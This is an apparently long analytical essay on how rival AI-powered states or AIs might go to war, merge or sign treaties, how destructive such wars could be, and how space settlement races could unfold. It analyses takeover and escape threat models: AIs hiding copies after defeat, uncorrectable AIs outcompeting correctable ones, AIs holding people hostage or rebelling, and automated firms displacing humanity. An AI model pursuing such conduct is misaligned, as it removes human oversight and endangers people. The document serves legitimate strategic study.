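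A slow AI takeoff might be fairly peaceful. The Metasophist borrows Samuel Huntington's 1958 argument that races to build better weapons are less likely to cause war than races to build more of them, because the next innovation could reverse the ranking, so no lead looks permanent. This would not reassure a state whose rival's AI was improving itself so quickly that the state was unlikely to overtake it.

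Making MAIM more reliable would mean keeping AI projects easy to attack. Delaney says its supporters might want data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and cybersecurity weak enough for rivals to see what the projects are doing. Rehman's co-authors have since argued for the opposite approach. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to discourage attacks by making the AI industry better able to survive them. Resilience reduces the temptation to strike even if a rival has misjudged the technology. But it also protects a leader who really is seeking domination, so it needs to be combined with credible restraint.

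Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. These are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, and an attack that only caused delay would leave more room for error. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for longer.

### Foreseeing the outcome

Two superintelligences might predict the result of a war so accurately that they would have no reason to fight it. Agreeing on the odds would be enough, even if neither knew who would win.

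Their estimates would not have to match exactly. In the example, each side's losses from fighting equal 10% of the prize, so disagreement prevents a deal only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120%. Superintelligences would probably disagree by less than human governments do. But if each side's losses were only 1% of the prize, estimates adding up to 103% would be enough to cause a war.

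Even perfect reasoners can disagree if they start from different assumptions, or priors. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational parties with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about a probability, but separately built AIs might have different priors. Suppose a new weapon has worked in 8 of 10 tests. An AI whose prior is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure would estimate the weapon's reliability at 9/12, or 75%. An AI whose prior is equivalent to two successes and eight failures would estimate it at 10/20, or 50%. After 800 successes in 1,000 tests, their estimates would differ by only about half a percentage point. Superintelligences could run many tests of individual weapons, but they would have no record of wars between superintelligences to learn from.

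Foresight alone also doesn't solve commitment problems. In the earlier example, B attacked because it foresaw A's rise. To avoid such a war, superintelligences would need to be good at making binding promises as well as predictions.

People would probably still make many of the decisions during takeoff. A leader whose AI predicted a 90% chance of defeat might suspect that the prediction was wrong, that the enemy had tampered with the system, or that the AI had its own reasons for wanting a surrender.

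## How rival AI powers could become one through conquest, merger or treaty

AI powers that avoid war at first may still eventually become one. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis, from *What is a Singleton?* (2005), is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom thinks this is more likely true than not. The agency would need the power to stop any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a dictatorship, a superintelligence or a democratic world republic whose citizens disagree. A singleton could therefore form through one power's victory or by agreement among rivals.

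Bostrom's main evidence is that people have gone from small bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances. But UN membership has grown from 51 states in 1945 to 193 today, which makes the trend less clear. Bostrom also argues that a singleton could solve problems that rivals can't, such as arms races, and that a disaster might build support for one, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. Better surveillance would make a singleton easier to run, though better cryptography might make it harder.

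Takeoff gives a more specific reason to expect consolidation. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay, argues that if several groups each held a decisive strategic advantage at different times, at least one would probably use it. For example, if each leader had a 70% chance of holding back, the chance that three in a row would all hold back is only 34%. Most of the essay's "multipolar" endings involve a joint superintelligence project or a treaty enforced by superintelligences, and Bostrom might count some of these as singletons.

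Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a 1% yearly chance of permanent union, AI powers would have a 63% chance of uniting within a century and a 99% chance within five centuries. But a balance of power could become permanent too. If that also had a 1% yearly chance, each outcome would have about a 50% chance of being the final one.

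A permanent balance is most plausible if defense ends up much stronger than attack. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, suggests that such an advantage could keep outsiders from ever disrupting a power's plans. Technological maturity would also help, because no new weapons would appear to upset the balance. The singleton hypothesis therefore looks strongest if one side gains a large lead during takeoff, and weaker if several powers reach maturity with their defenses intact.

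### Conquest

Bressler and colleagues assumed in their model that the loser of a war disappears, but a defeated AI could be hard to eliminate. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a ruling AI institution could store copies of its software around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy it. A losing AI could do the same. If it had hidden 50 copies, and the winner had an independent 95% chance of finding each, the winner would have only about an 8% chance of finding them all.

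A hidden copy isn't much of a threat by itself, though. To become a military power again, it would need computers, electricity and either factories or human helpers. The winner might do better to control data centers and chip production than to search every hard drive. It would have to maintain that control indefinitely, because a stored copy doesn't age.

AI could hold conquered territory more easily than people have. Human conquerors usually need local officials, police and workers, who can rebel or refuse to cooperate. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could use loyal AI for all these jobs and even assign an AI to watch each person. By their figures, roughly as much computing power as a human brain has cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. A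 hundredfold fall in price, which is within the range they report for past decades, would cut this to about 7% of that output. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival military.

But the winner's AIs might not understand what a more capable AI was doing, so the winner might have to ban any AI more capable than its own. It would also need to be sure its own AI was loyal, because a government that won with AI it couldn't control might then lose power to that AI or to whoever did control it.

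Conquest might not involve much fighting. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if it quickly reached superintelligence. The project might disarm other militaries without bloodshed, sabotage rival projects or outgrow other economies. Other countries could try to stop this by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until the project shared its model. A private company would be less likely to end up in charge, because its own government could see what was happening and take it over.

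### Merger

AI powers could also unite voluntarily. In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai compares two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, while companies that merge have to manage more people with interests of their own. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own.

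Two AIs that built a successor together would have to check it only while building it, which Dai thinks would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. They could also hand over their weapons and computers to it in stages, so that neither gained much by cheating at any one stage. Dai concludes that any society of AIs might merge into a singleton. AIs that can't build a successor could instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, but Dai notes that this might leave two blocs, with no third party to check an agreement between them.

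#### Choosing the weights

In the earlier example, A and B disputed a prize worth 100. A had a 60% chance of winning a war, and war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Suppose the prize is now getting one's way completely. Instead of fighting, A and B build a merged agent that weights their goals by their chances of victory, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The agent can pursue either goal alone or choose a project that serves both fairly well.

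| What the merged agent pursues | Value to A | Value to B | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's goal only | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| B's goal only | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| A project that serves both | 80 | 70 | 76 |

The agent chooses the joint project, and both sides do much better than they would by fighting. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives an example of such overlapping goals. If one group cares about bliss and another about wisdom, a society of blissful, wise beings could satisfy both.

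Weights that match the chances of victory don't always work. If A's chance were 80%, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give A's goal alone a score of 80 and the joint project 78. The merged agent would pursue only A's goal and leave B with nothing. B would therefore refuse to merge, since war would be worth 20 − 10 = 10 to it. But weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would lead to the joint project, which both sides prefer to war.

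The weights also differ from shares of resources. If A and B both wanted as much as possible of the same thing, an agent that gave A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4 would give all of it to A, since each unit would count for more if A had it. The agent would divide resources 60–40 if every tenfold increase in either side's resources added the same value for that side. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little gain from compromise between groups that value resources in proportion to their amount and want to use them differently. Such groups might do better to agree on a fixed division and stay separate.

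#### When the two sides disagree about the facts

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks how a shared AI should act if its owners have different beliefs. Critch proves that fixed weights are then generally inefficient, meaning that both owners would expect to do better under some other policy. An efficient AI judges each side's interests by that side's own beliefs. It also changes the weights as it learns, so that each side's weight is proportional to

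starting weight × probability that side gave to what the AI has observed

The side whose predictions turn out better therefore gains influence. If the two sides have the same beliefs, the weights never change.

Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but a robot that gave fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's utilities would not choose it.

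The same rule could shift much of the power between A and B. Suppose they start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and B gives a 90% chance to an event that A thinks is 50% likely. If the event happens, A's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and B's becomes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so A's share of the total falls from 60% to 45%. If ten such events happened in a row, A's share would fall below 0.5%. A would have accepted this risk when it signed, because it would have put the chance of all ten at about one in a thousand.

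A difference in patience has a similar effect. If A values benefits 10% less for each year of delay and B values them only 1% less, A's share of the weight falls from 60% to 37% over ten years, even if they agree about everything else. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that an AI serving both would need rewards that depend on the past as well as the present.

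Critch assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still disagrees. The paper leaves open how to ensure that both prefer the deal to their fallback, in this case war. Enforcement could also be a problem if the owners are governments. Two AIs that had shut down after merging couldn't object to losing a bet, but a government that had lost nearly all its influence might try to take back control.

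Today's AIs are far from being able to merge this way, because they have no explicit goals to average and nobody can verify that a new model will pursue an agreed goal. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai also notes that an AI that people can shut down or modify might be unable to merge with one that they can't. If so, and if merging gave AIs a large advantage, competition would favor AIs that people can't correct.

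#### Organizations without a size limit

AIs that already share a goal wouldn't need to merge to act together. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai argues that companies stop growing mainly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved. Employees have their own interests, so companies must monitor them and deal with internal politics. If all the workers were AIs loyal to the chief executive, most of these costs would disappear.

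For example, suppose an organization with *n* members has fixed overheads of 500, and each pair of members costs 0.001 to coordinate. The cost per member is then roughly 500/*n* + 0.0005*n*, which is lowest at 1,000 members. If coordination became 100 times cheaper, the cost per member would be lowest at 10,000 members. If coordination were free, the cost per member would keep falling as the organization grew.

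Dai thinks some countries might put their whole economies under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a single leader, and outcompete countries that refused. This is a good reason to expect much larger organizations, but a weaker reason to expect a single world power, because rival countries could do the same. The strategy would produce a lasting winner only if one country adopted it first or started with more resources.

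### Treaty

A treaty could leave the powers separate while stopping them from racing or fighting. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties don't trust each other.

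Computing power is easier to check than an AI's abilities, but a fixed limit on it would weaken every year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. After five years at that rate, the permitted computing power could train a model that would have needed 243 times as much at the start. The treaty would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the research that makes training more efficient. Research is harder to police, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that benign AI work is difficult to tell from dangerous work.

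The agreement could also lead to fighting. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would let states use sanctions and, if other methods failed, limited cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. This might keep the peace among members but risk war with a country that refused to join.

A more ambitious treaty would put an AI in charge of enforcement, like Consensus-1 in one fictional scenario. MacAskill describes how this might work. Two countries would build an AGI whose goal was to enforce their treaty, and make all their military and police AIs obey the treaty too. They would keep copies of the enforcer in many places, and could reload the original to check whether later versions had changed. Each country would have to verify that the other had no forces outside the system. Building the enforcer together would let both countries watch the whole process,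 but a hidden instruction that made it favor one country would amount to conquest by that country.

#### Whether a treaty could last forever

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AGI-based institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. One reason is that copies can correct one another's mistakes. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of making a given mistake, a majority of three copies would make it 0.03% of the time, and a majority of nine would make it about once in 80 million cases. But the mistakes might not be independent, because one misleading argument could convince every copy. To reduce this risk, the institution could give its copies different information, or avoid dangerous ideas by halting progress in philosophy and even technology.

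Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about keeping an AI's goals stable than about preserving information. Their conclusion also requires an institution that no outsider can challenge, except perhaps an alien civilization. It therefore applies to a treaty among parties that hold most of the world's military and economic power, but not to a treaty between two states that a third could overtake.

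A permanent treaty would also have to settle how much influence each member gets. MacAskill and Hadshar favor fixed voting weights, because a country could otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. They concede that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate. They also suggest an interim arrangement that members would renegotiate after some years, with the help of better AI. But a member that had grown much stronger by then could demand better terms, so renegotiation might bring back the danger of war unless the enforcer stayed in control during it.

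### Cost, speed and who is left out

Conquest could be by far the most destructive route, but it might take only days if one side had a large enough lead. A merger could be almost as quick once the AIs could verify their joint successor, and would destroy very little. Treaties between governments usually take much longer. *Idea* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes preparing for a treaty. Once a panel of experts confirmed that AI had crossed an agreed threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and hold an international convention. A month is very little time to design a permanent world order, though it might be enough for a temporary one.

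All these routes favor those who can fight. If each party's interests are weighted by its chance of winning a war, a state with a 1% chance gets a weight of 1%, and people with no chance get no weight. A 1% weight could still be valuable in a much richer world, but people with no weight would have to rely on the goodwill of others.

A merger between AIs could be especially bad for humans. The economist Robin Hanson hoped that people could live comfortably off their property if the laws that protected them also kept the peace among AIs. Dai replies that merged AIs would not need such laws. People in a victorious state might not be safe either. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a tail risk in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

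Weaker states could lose influence even under a fairly generous treaty. MacAskill and Hadshar propose that a coalition of democracies control the first AGI project, with larger countries getting more votes. They reject one vote per country partly because around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Small states may also have little to bargain with. *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026) argues that a country with a huge lead in productivity would gain less from trading with them.

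Leaving out a state that can still fight is more dangerous. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong, and a side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. C has a 50% chance against A or B alone but only a 33% chance against both together, so it has a reason to attack before they finish uniting. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that excluded countries might steal the project's model, cut corners on safety or bomb the project. They recommend offering these countries large benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty. The assurances would have to hold after the new power became too strong to challenge, so C would probably want a say in how A and B built it.

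## How destructive the war would be and what would happen to human bystanders

A war of conquest between AI powers could be over in days and kill almost nobody, or it could kill most of humanity. Its total damage is roughly

military output per month × damage per unit of output × length in months

AI could increase some of the factors that determine a war's total damage and reduce others. If it multiplied the rate of output by 20 and the damage per unit of output by 3, but made the war a thirtieth as long, total damage would only double. The harm to people also depends on which targets the two sides choose and how the fighting ends.

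### Nuclear war as a yardstick

In a large nuclear war, famine might kill far more people than the explosions. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The table gives three of their scenarios, each assuming a one-week war.

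| War | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Starved by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan (smaller) | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan (larger) | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

From the second row to the third, the number of weapons rises almost ninefold but famine deaths only double. One reason is that the model includes only 6.7 billion people, so deaths cannot rise in proportion to the number of weapons. So a somewhat smaller war might not be much less deadly. The largest scenario in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) uses 2,000 warheads, partly because its committee thinks countries would probably use only about half of their arsenals.

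The famine figures are for a scenario in which international food trade stops and countries adapt only in limited ways. If trade continued and farmers quickly switched to hardier crops and other foods, many, perhaps all, of these deaths might be avoided. Researchers also disagree on a more basic question, which is how much soot the fires would produce and spread. Reisner and colleagues, whom the same review cites, predict much less. The National Academies did no modeling of their own and gave no death toll, but they found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the bombs to the fires, the climate and the harvests.

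CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, suggests that famine and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the blasts. Toon helped produce the figures in the table, so this isn't independent support for them.

Engineered pandemics might be a greater threat to humanity's survival than nuclear war. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that one would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. These are personal judgments, and others rank the dangers differently. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI threaten end of humanity* (Lay, 2026) reports that a Lancet commission put those two dangers at the top of a list of 17 threats to health. According to *Extinction of the human species*, nuclear war is unlikely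 to cause extinction directly.

### What AI would change

AI will probably increase the damage a given effort can do, because cyberattacks and pathogens cost much less than armies. Greater accuracy would have the opposite effect, since a weapon that reliably hits its target can carry a smaller explosive, and an attacker that can disable a rival's computers may not need to bomb them.

Automated industry could increase output enormously. Suppose robot factories double military production every six months. In a four-year war, each side would produce 128 times as much in the last six months as in the first six. About half of the war's weapons would be made in those last six months, so ending the war slightly earlier would prevent a great deal of destruction.

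AI could shorten wars by speeding up decisions and attacks, but that wouldn't necessarily make them less destructive. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch describes a "flash war" between two countries that use AI to monitor each other's weapons. Each promises all-out retaliation, one monitoring system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In one version the retaliation is automatic, and in another, people misled by the faulty system order it. A slower war gives outsiders more chances to make peace but could be just as deadly. Critch imagines one in which both sides reluctantly keep building robots to kill each other's citizens until nobody is left.

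#### Choice of targets

Enemies often limit wars by sparing each other's cities or not using certain weapons. Goldstein compares this to a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war.

| | Other side limits the war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both limit the war. But if one side thinks there is a probability *q* that its enemy will limit the war, then limiting it is worth 0.4*q* to that side and total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2*q*. That side should therefore limit the war only if *q* is more than one half.

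This level of trust is harder to reach with an AI that has no cities or civilians of its own to lose. Its data centers may also be inside human cities, so that even an enemy who wanted to spare civilians would struggle to do so. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, clearly separating military from civilian AIs, and publishing "price lists" that match each human city to a particular group of computers. (The physicist Leo Szilard proposed price lists for nuclear war in 1955.)

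Two AI powers at war might have no shared interest in protecting people. They could agree to spare each other's chip factories and still destroy any city that got in the way.

#### How the fighting ends

People grow tired of war, and governments that lose too many soldiers may face revolt. A war between automated armies wouldn't have these limits, so it might continue until one side ran out of factories or energy. An AI that expected the winner to delete it would also have little reason to surrender, and might use its most destructive weapons before it lost.

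A war that ended in a deal would probably do the least damage. Fighting gives each side evidence of the other's strength, and AI powers might learn from it quickly enough to settle after a few battles. But a settlement made during a war faces the same commitment problem as one made before it, particularly if one side is still growing faster.

### When people are a party to the war

Goldstein's analysis of war between AI and humanity applies when AIs have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as people.

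In a war between two AI powers, people who controlled nuclear weapons, power stations or a way to turn off one of the AIs might still have enough power to bargain for their safety. But either AI might see them as a threat to eliminate first. Goldstein points out that off switches are especially hard to negotiate over, because accepting one makes an AI weaker in any later dispute. Human leaders might not even try to negotiate, because many would assume that an AI could only ever be an obedient tool and that humans were certain to win.

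People and AIs could also end up on opposite sides of a civil war, particularly in a state with weak institutions. Goldstein notes that most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most war deaths, and fears that treating capable AIs as slaves would give them a motive to rebel. Leaders might also start a conflict with AIs to distract voters who had lost their jobs to AIs. Goldstein considers several remedies, including political rights for AIs and property rights that would let them trade with people. Trade could also protect bystanders, since two AI powers that profited from dealing with people would both lose by harming them.

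### People caught between two AIs

The countries most at risk of nuclear attack are the nuclear powers, their allies and the states they are fighting. *No Place to Hide?* therefore expects the Southern Hemisphere to fare better than the Northern, and notes that many remote islands are unlikely to be targets. A war between AI powers could put other places in danger, because a neutral country might host one side's data centers.

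Distance would give much less protection against the indirect effects. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, even a limited nuclear exchange could cause food prices to soar and water and power systems to collapse far from any explosion. AI powers would have a particular reason to attack electricity supplies, since their rivals' computers need power, but people need the same electricity to pump water and refrigerate food. An AI with its own reactors might survive years of darkened skies that ruined most harvests. If so, the prospect of famine would restrain it less than a government is restrained.

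#### People as hostages

An AI that cares about people has more to lose from war, so its enemies can demand more by threatening one. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so B could get at most 50 in a peaceful deal. Suppose A also counts the expected deaths of people it wants to protect as a loss of 40, while B doesn't care about them. War is now worth only 10 to A, so B can demand up to 90.

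Both sides now prefer a wider range of deals to war, so war may be less likely, but A will probably have to accept worse terms. If A could convince B that it would never give in to threats against people, B would have no reason to make them. But B might test this claim, and A would then have to let people die or abandon its policy. An AI indifferent to people could also protect its data centers by putting them in crowded cities, where only an equally indifferent enemy would bomb them.

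#### People as allies and hosts

Early AI powers would need people to run power stations, build chips and defend territory. Each AI would therefore have good reason to protect the people who did this work for it and to attack those who did it for its enemy. This protection would weaken as robots took over the work. People would therefore have the most bargaining power early on, when they may least understand how much they need it. An AI that promised at that stage to look after them might have no reason to keep its word later.

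### Displacement without an attack

AI powers could make Earth uninhabitable for people by preparing for war, even if they never fought one. In one of Critch's stories, automated companies trade with one another so quickly that governments can't follow what they do. People benefit at first, as the companies build free homes, and give away cars and even yachts to discourage opposition. Three of the companies then begin to cover the planet with factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they divide Earth and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own in case of a future war. The factories eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

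Critch tells several versions of the story, in which different companies, banks and governments take the crucial steps, but all of them end the same way. They illustrate that making one company's AI safe might not help, because competition would reward another company for taking its place. For example, suppose two powers start with the same amount of industry. One doubles its industry every year, while the other sets aside land for people and doubles only nine times in ten years, which leaves it half as large as the first. If the smaller power expects a war, it may decide to use that land for industry instead.

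These stories describe a way that competition could go wrong but don't show that it is likely. People would presumably notice long before the oxygen ran out. Critch answers that by the time they did, stopping the companies might require a civil war against them and everyone who depended on them. That is most plausible if nearly all the capable AI works for the companies. If governments and citizens had equally good AI, they might see the danger earlier and have more power to stop it.

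### Whether an AI that protects people can compete

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is a reason to expect that they could. The assumption is that if an AI with goals hostile to people could gain influence over the long-run future in some way, people with equally capable AI could do the same. If people and the AIs working for them began with 70% of the world's resources, they should therefore end up with about 70% of the influence. This influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, because people may not decide until later what they want to do with it.

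The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in a symmetrical game where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

Christiano discusses about ten ways the assumption could fail even if people manage to give AI the right goals. Some matter especially in war. People are fragile, and keeping them alive takes resources that an enemy can spend on weapons. Under the simplest contest success function, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources spent on fighting. If two sides start with equal resources and one spends 30% of its share on food, shelter and protection for people, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 41% (0.7/1.7). An AI with a simple goal may also be easier for its makers to check, and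 its copies may cooperate more easily.

The proof also doesn't cover games in which both sides can lose. Suppose two equally strong AIs, A and B, face a war with a 40% chance of ruining the world and a 30% chance of victory for each. B cares only about being in control, so it values victory at 100 and anything else at 0. A cares about people. It values its own victory at 100 and B's at 60, because B would at least leave most people alive.

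War is worth 30 to B, so B prefers fighting to surrender. For A, war is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 48, which is less than the 60 it gets by surrendering. A should therefore surrender, even though it is as strong as B. A would fight only if B's victory were worth less than about 43 to it. People might survive A's surrender, but they would lose most of their influence over the future.

### Why AIs might spare Earth

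After a war, the winner might have to give up very little to leave people alone. If an AI controlled all of the Sun's output and gave people a millionth of it, they would get 2,000 times as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight. Even an AI with mostly alien goals might care about people enough to do this, or might spare them because it had promised to, or because other AIs it traded with cared about them.

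This argument is much weaker during the war, when Earth's land, metals and power stations may be nearly everything the two sides have. An AI that would give up Earth once it had the rest of the solar system might be unwilling to give up a tenth of its factories while a rival was catching up. The argument also works only if the AI cares about people at least slightly, since an AI that didn't might not leave even a tiny share unused. Sparing humanity could also mean much less than sparing Earth. Keeping a few thousand people alive in a shelter might take the fewest resources.

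Two rival AIs could each leave farmland and clean water for people without falling behind the other if they agreed to set aside the same amount. The agreement would be fairly easy to check, since farms are visible from above. But a third power that refused to join could use its own land for factories and outgrow them both.

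## War over the settlement of space

Almost everything that AI powers could eventually fight over lies off Earth. Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy, and the Sun is one of roughly 250 billion stars in our galaxy. Early claims to these resources could also be permanent. Davidson, in the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, imagines a country that produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Its rivals would catch up once everyone reached the limits of technology, unless the country had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources.

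Rivals within the solar system could watch each other closely and fight quickly, because light takes only about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune. Conflict between stars would be much slower, since even the nearest other star is more than four light years away.

### The solar system

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate in *Eternity in six hours* how quickly machines could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The machines start with one square kilometer of solar panels on the planet, which power the mining of Mercury and the launch of the material into orbit. There it is made into more collectors, which beam back power for more mining. Even if each batch takes five years to build and position, the machines take the whole planet apart in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

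*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum essay, argues that this feedback gives a large advantage to whoever starts first. It estimates that the first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years, so a rival starting then would have to spend $40 billion to match the first mover's initial investment of $500 million.

A head start could become permanent when the space or material runs out. Suppose two powers make the same initial investment and their solar collectors double in area every year. A power that starts three years early keeps eight times the collector area of its rival, so it ends up with 89% of the total. If the collectors doubled every month, a head start of three months would give it the same share.

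Commenters on the essay doubt that anyone would get much of a head start. Powers with self-replicating factories would all race to expand, and an industrial project this large would be hard to hide. The essay gives only about a 20% chance that someone could hide one, and then only briefly. Open competition for position may be a more likely cause of war, because collectors closer to the Sun can shade a rival's.

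Some powers might not compete for space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that AI controlled by companies, police forces or governments might have no mandate to settle space. A hostile AI without this limit could then outgrow the defensive AI.

*Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017) argues that planets are deathtraps in a war within the solar system, since they can't dodge and a spacefaring power could steer an asteroid into one. This is convincing if the planet has no defenses in space, but an asteroid could take years to arrive, and a defender with similar technology might push it off course. Townsend's *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* argues that states wrongly believe offense dominates in Earth orbit, and that this belief is making an arms race worse.

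### The race to other stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who send out "seeds" that land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and send out more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights, so each oasis belongs to whoever arrives first. The settlers may start with many different goals, but the frontier eventually belongs to those who advance at the highest average speed they can sustain.

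That speed is the distance between settlements divided by the time spent growing and traveling. Settlers can't leave too early, because each colony has to launch enough seeds for at least one to survive on average. Suppose each trip is 50 light years, seeds travel at half the speed of light, and one in 1,000 survives. If a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every two years, it can launch 1,000 seeds after 20 years. Its descendants then advance 50 light years every 120 years. Settlers who stay at each star for 100 years, perhaps to build something they value, need 200 years to go as far, so they would find nearly every star already taken.

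The "burning" happens when settlers divert resources from everything else they might value into reaching the next star. This can happen without fighting, and Hanson leaves out differences in how hard an oasis is to defend. But settlers must act independently for enough generations for the fastest to pull ahead. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

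Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would leave little time for this kind of selection, because a civilization would launch probes directly at every galaxy it could reach instead of hopping from star to star. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could copy itself and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. The energy figures assume that collectors capture a third of the Sun's output and that launchers lose half of the energy they receive.

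| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time needed to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The 30-gram machine is a speculative assumption. With a 500-ton machine, based on a much more conservative design from 1980, collecting the energy for these three options would take about 900 to 11,400 years. That is still far less than the millions of years the probes would travel.

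Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asks whether competition would push settlers to burn much more than this. If a group can convert mass perfectly into energy, and makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and uses the rest as fuel, the probes' speed as a share of light speed is

√(1 − *f*²)

Using half of the mass as fuel gives 87% of light speed, using 90% gives 99.5%, and using 99% gives 99.995%. Extra fuel soon adds very little speed, but a little may be enough to win. Over a million light years, a probe travelling at 99.995% of light speed arrives about 5,000 years sooner than one travelling at 99.5%.

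Sandberg therefore concludes that if two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one takes everything, because it can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster. The poorer group's best hope is surprise. It could also settle nearby stars first and use their resources for a faster launch. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group that would otherwise take 361 years to reach a distant target gets there in 214 this way, ahead of a richer rival that takes 240, although the rival could have used the same method.

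A probe that launches later can arrive sooner if the delay makes it faster. On a trip of a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the probe's speed by about a billionth of the speed of light. Rivals might therefore wait until their technology matures, which would give them time to negotiate or fight.

### Attack and defense between stars

A projectile moving at a large fraction of light speed needs no explosive. One kilogram at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 3.3 megatons of TNT. If an attacker launches it from 10 light years away, it arrives after 20 years, but light from the launch arrives after 10, so a defender who sees the launch has 10 years to prepare. Faster projectiles carry more energy and give less warning, as the table shows for the same distance.

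| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy per kilogram | Travel time | Longest possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 megatons | 20 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 28 megatons | 11.1 years | 13 months |
| 99% | 131 megatons | 10.1 years | 5 weeks |

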